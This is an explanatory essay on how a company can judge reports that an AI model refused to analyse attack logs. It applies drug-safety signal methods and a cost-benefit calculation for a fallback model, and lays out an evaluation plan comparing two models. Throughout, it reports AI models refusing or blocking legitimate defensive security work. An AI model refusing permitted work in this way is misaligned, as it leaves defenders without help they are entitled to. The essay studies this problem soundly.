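Further study doesn't always confirm a signal. Some patients taking GLP-1 agonists, a class of weight-loss and diabetes drugs, reported suicidal thoughts. In European reports, *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* found an odds ratio of 2.05 for semaglutide compared with dulaglutide, another GLP-1 agonist. *Postmarket safety profile of suicide/self-injury for GLP-1 receptor agonist* found a ratio of 0.16 for the whole class, which taken literally would mean that the drugs protect people. The two analyses used different comparison groups, and neither ratio measures risk. In January 2026 the US drug regulator reported no increase in risk in 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients or in the insurance records of 2.2 million people (FDA, 2026). It asked the makers to remove the warning from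 their labels. The investigation had taken two and a half years, longer than most AI models stay on the market.

### What a reporting system for refusals would need

Public collections of AI incidents were not built for this purpose. The best known, the AI Incident Database, gathers cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, mostly from news coverage, and a blocked request seldom makes the news on its own.

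A useful report of a refusal would give the date, the model and version, how the model was accessed, the kind of work, the number of attempts, the request itself with any secrets removed, and the provider's block notice if there was one. The system would also have to accept complaints about other faults, which are needed for comparison to calculate the odds ratio. Someone would have to remove duplicates, because one blocked investigation could enter the database through the company, a news site and three posts on X.

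Cutroneo and colleagues say that a high ratio is only a first screen, and that experts must review the individual cases before anyone infers a cause. They also warn that spontaneous reports work best for rare events that are usually caused by drugs, and badly for common ones with many causes, such as heart attacks. By analogy, a reporting system for AI models would be good at finding unusual blocks, which come with a notice that identifies the cause, and poor at finding a small rise in wrong answers.

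Protecting privacy would be harder, because attack logs contain stolen credentials and details of a company's weaknesses. Medicine has a similar difficulty, since regulators usually can't publish the written accounts that experts most need. In 2025 Anthropic's privacy rules kept its engineers from reading many of the conversations in which Claude had gone wrong, unless the user had sent them in as feedback.

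Even a good reporting system would only show where to look for problems. It wouldn't show how often defenders get blocked unless providers also reported how many comparable requests their models answered.

### Acting before the rate is known

The CDC stopped a vaccination programme while it still considered the vaccine's harm unproven. Whether to act depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the evidence, so it can be sensible to act on a story that proves very little.

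Suppose a fallback model would cost a company $20,000 to prepare, and being locked out of its hosted model in an emergency would cost it $1 million. If the fallback would prevent the whole loss, it is worth the money if the chance of a lockout exceeds 20,000/1,000,000, or 2%. If it would prevent only half the loss, the chance has to exceed 4%.

That is the chance of having an emergency and being locked out during it while the fallback is still usable. If there is a 10% chance of a serious break-in during that time, the fallback is worth $20,000 only if the hosted model fails in more than one in five break-ins.

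A company can make this decision with a rough estimate of the refusal rate. Suppose a team's only experience with its hosted model is one refused attack log. With the same uniform prior, its expected refusal rate is two-thirds, although the true rate remains very uncertain. If we treat two-thirds as the chance of failure in a break-in, the overall risk of a lockout is 6.7%, and the fallback prevents an expected loss of $67,000. For a team with 99 successes before its first refusal, the expected refusal rate is about 2% and the risk of a lockout is 0.2%, so the fallback prevents an expected loss of only $2,000, far less than its cost.

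Hugging Face's advice to have a model ready can therefore be sound for many companies even though the refusal rate is unknown. Even without refusals, the fallback keeps an attacker's data and any stolen credentials inside the company, and it would have worked during the nearly three weeks in June when nobody could use Fable 5.

The advice is weaker for companies that would have to pay much more. At a cost of $200,000, the break-even chance rises to 20%. Bianco points out that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open models is its business, and that most organisations lack that expertise. In the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a company without an expensive server could do the same, and another replied that four of NVIDIA's small Spark computers would run GLM-5.2 well enough. The second reader gave no results, so a company should test this setup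 before relying on it.

Applying for verified access to a hosted model takes a few hours and may be a cheaper first step. If approval cut the chance of a lockout from 5% to 1%, refusals alone would no longer justify the $20,000 fallback.

This kind of calculation can't support a claim about national policy, because a government that loosens safeguards changes the risk for everyone, including the victims of attackers who get more help. The Hugging Face case is only one example of a blocked defender. To judge David Sacks's proposal, we would need to know how many defenders the safeguards block, how much that harms them, how many attacks the safeguards prevent, and how many attackers would use another model instead.

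RotaShield shows how much the other figures matter. Rotavirus killed about 20 children a year in the United States and about 600,000 worldwide. The American committee withdrew its recommendation partly because oral rehydration could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus. In a country where rotavirus killed many thousands, the vaccine could have been worth using even if it caused one or two bowel obstructions per 10,000 infants. In either country, even a precise rate of harm would not have been enough to decide without an estimate of the benefit.

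### What to do on hearing such a story

Suppose a security manager reads that Claude refused to analyse an attack and that GLM-5.2 analysed it. The manager should first write down the exact claim that matters to the company, such as "From our account, Claude blocks more of our log analysis than GLM-5.2 does." Unlike "GLM-5.2 is better", which is too vague to test, this claim could be shown to be false because it names the models, the work and the access path.

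The manager can next ask what the teller recorded. A block notice and the request that produced it can prove that the block happened. The number of attempts, the date and the type of account show whether the manager's own team is in a similar position. If the teller kept none of these, the story may still be true, but the manager can use it for little more than deciding what to test.

Then someone should rerun the case with the original request, or the closest equivalent if the teller won't share it. If the material might get the account flagged, they should get the provider's agreement first. The rerun has to match the original circumstances as well as the wording. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments at Anthropic kept the company's own engineers from seeing it for a time. If a tester can't reproduce a problem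 but used a different version or started from a clean session, that is weak evidence against the story.

If the decision still depends on the answer, the last step is to test both models on a sample of the company's own tasks. Old incidents are good material because the team already knows what the attacker did, and the models can't have memorised the answers if the company never published them.

A small plan might use 40 tasks from separate incidents and test two models, each through two access routes, running every task five times per route. That makes 800 runs. Claude could run through an ordinary account and an approved one, and GLM-5.2 on the company's machines and through a hosting service. Comparing the results from a model's two routes would show how much the route matters for that model.

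Each combination of model and route gets 200 runs, but they are worth far less than 200 separate tasks. In the earlier example of a model that refuses half of all requests, differences between tasks contributed 0.12 to the variance, differences in phrasing 0.05, and chance 0.08. With one phrasing per task, more runs reduce only the last of these:

| Design for one model and route | Runs | Standard error of the refusal rate |
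|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, once each | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 40 tasks, five times each | 200 | 6.8 points |
| 200 tasks, once each | 200 | 3.5 points |

Running 40 tasks five times each is about as informative as running 54 tasks once each. If a model refuses a log because it contains one piece of malicious code, it will probably refuse that log all five times. OpenAI ran each of its 138 problems 64 times, but a correct solution without a function called "get_annotation" would have kept failing no matter how many runs were added. The September 2025 faults affected users in a similar way. Once Anthropic's system had sent someone's request to the wrong server, it tended to send their follow-up requests there too, so ten bad answers in a row could have a single cause. Spreading the runs over several days helps with that kind of fault.

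The difference is greatest when nothing goes wrong. If a model refuses in none of the 200 runs, it could still consistently refuse about 7% of tasks of this kind, because the team has seen only 40 tasks. Applying the rule of three to the 200 runs would misleadingly put its refusal rate below 1.5%.

Suppose half of the variation between tasks is common to both models, because the same logs are awkward for each. The plan then has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 20 percentage points between the models. That is enough to tell whether one model blocks most of the company's work and the other hardly any, but detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy would take about 160 tasks. Running 200 tasks once each, for the same total of 800 runs, would reduce the detectable gap to about 11 points.

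The five runs are still useful if the company has only 40 suitable incidents or lacks the resources to prepare more. They separate tasks the model always refuses from those it refuses occasionally, which a user could complete by trying again. They also show whether the model can repeat a correct analysis.

Grading is most of the work. At three minutes per result, 800 runs take 40 hours to grade. Software can do much of it, but a person should read every failure that might change the decision, with the model's name hidden, and check whether the model, a filter or the answer key was at fault.
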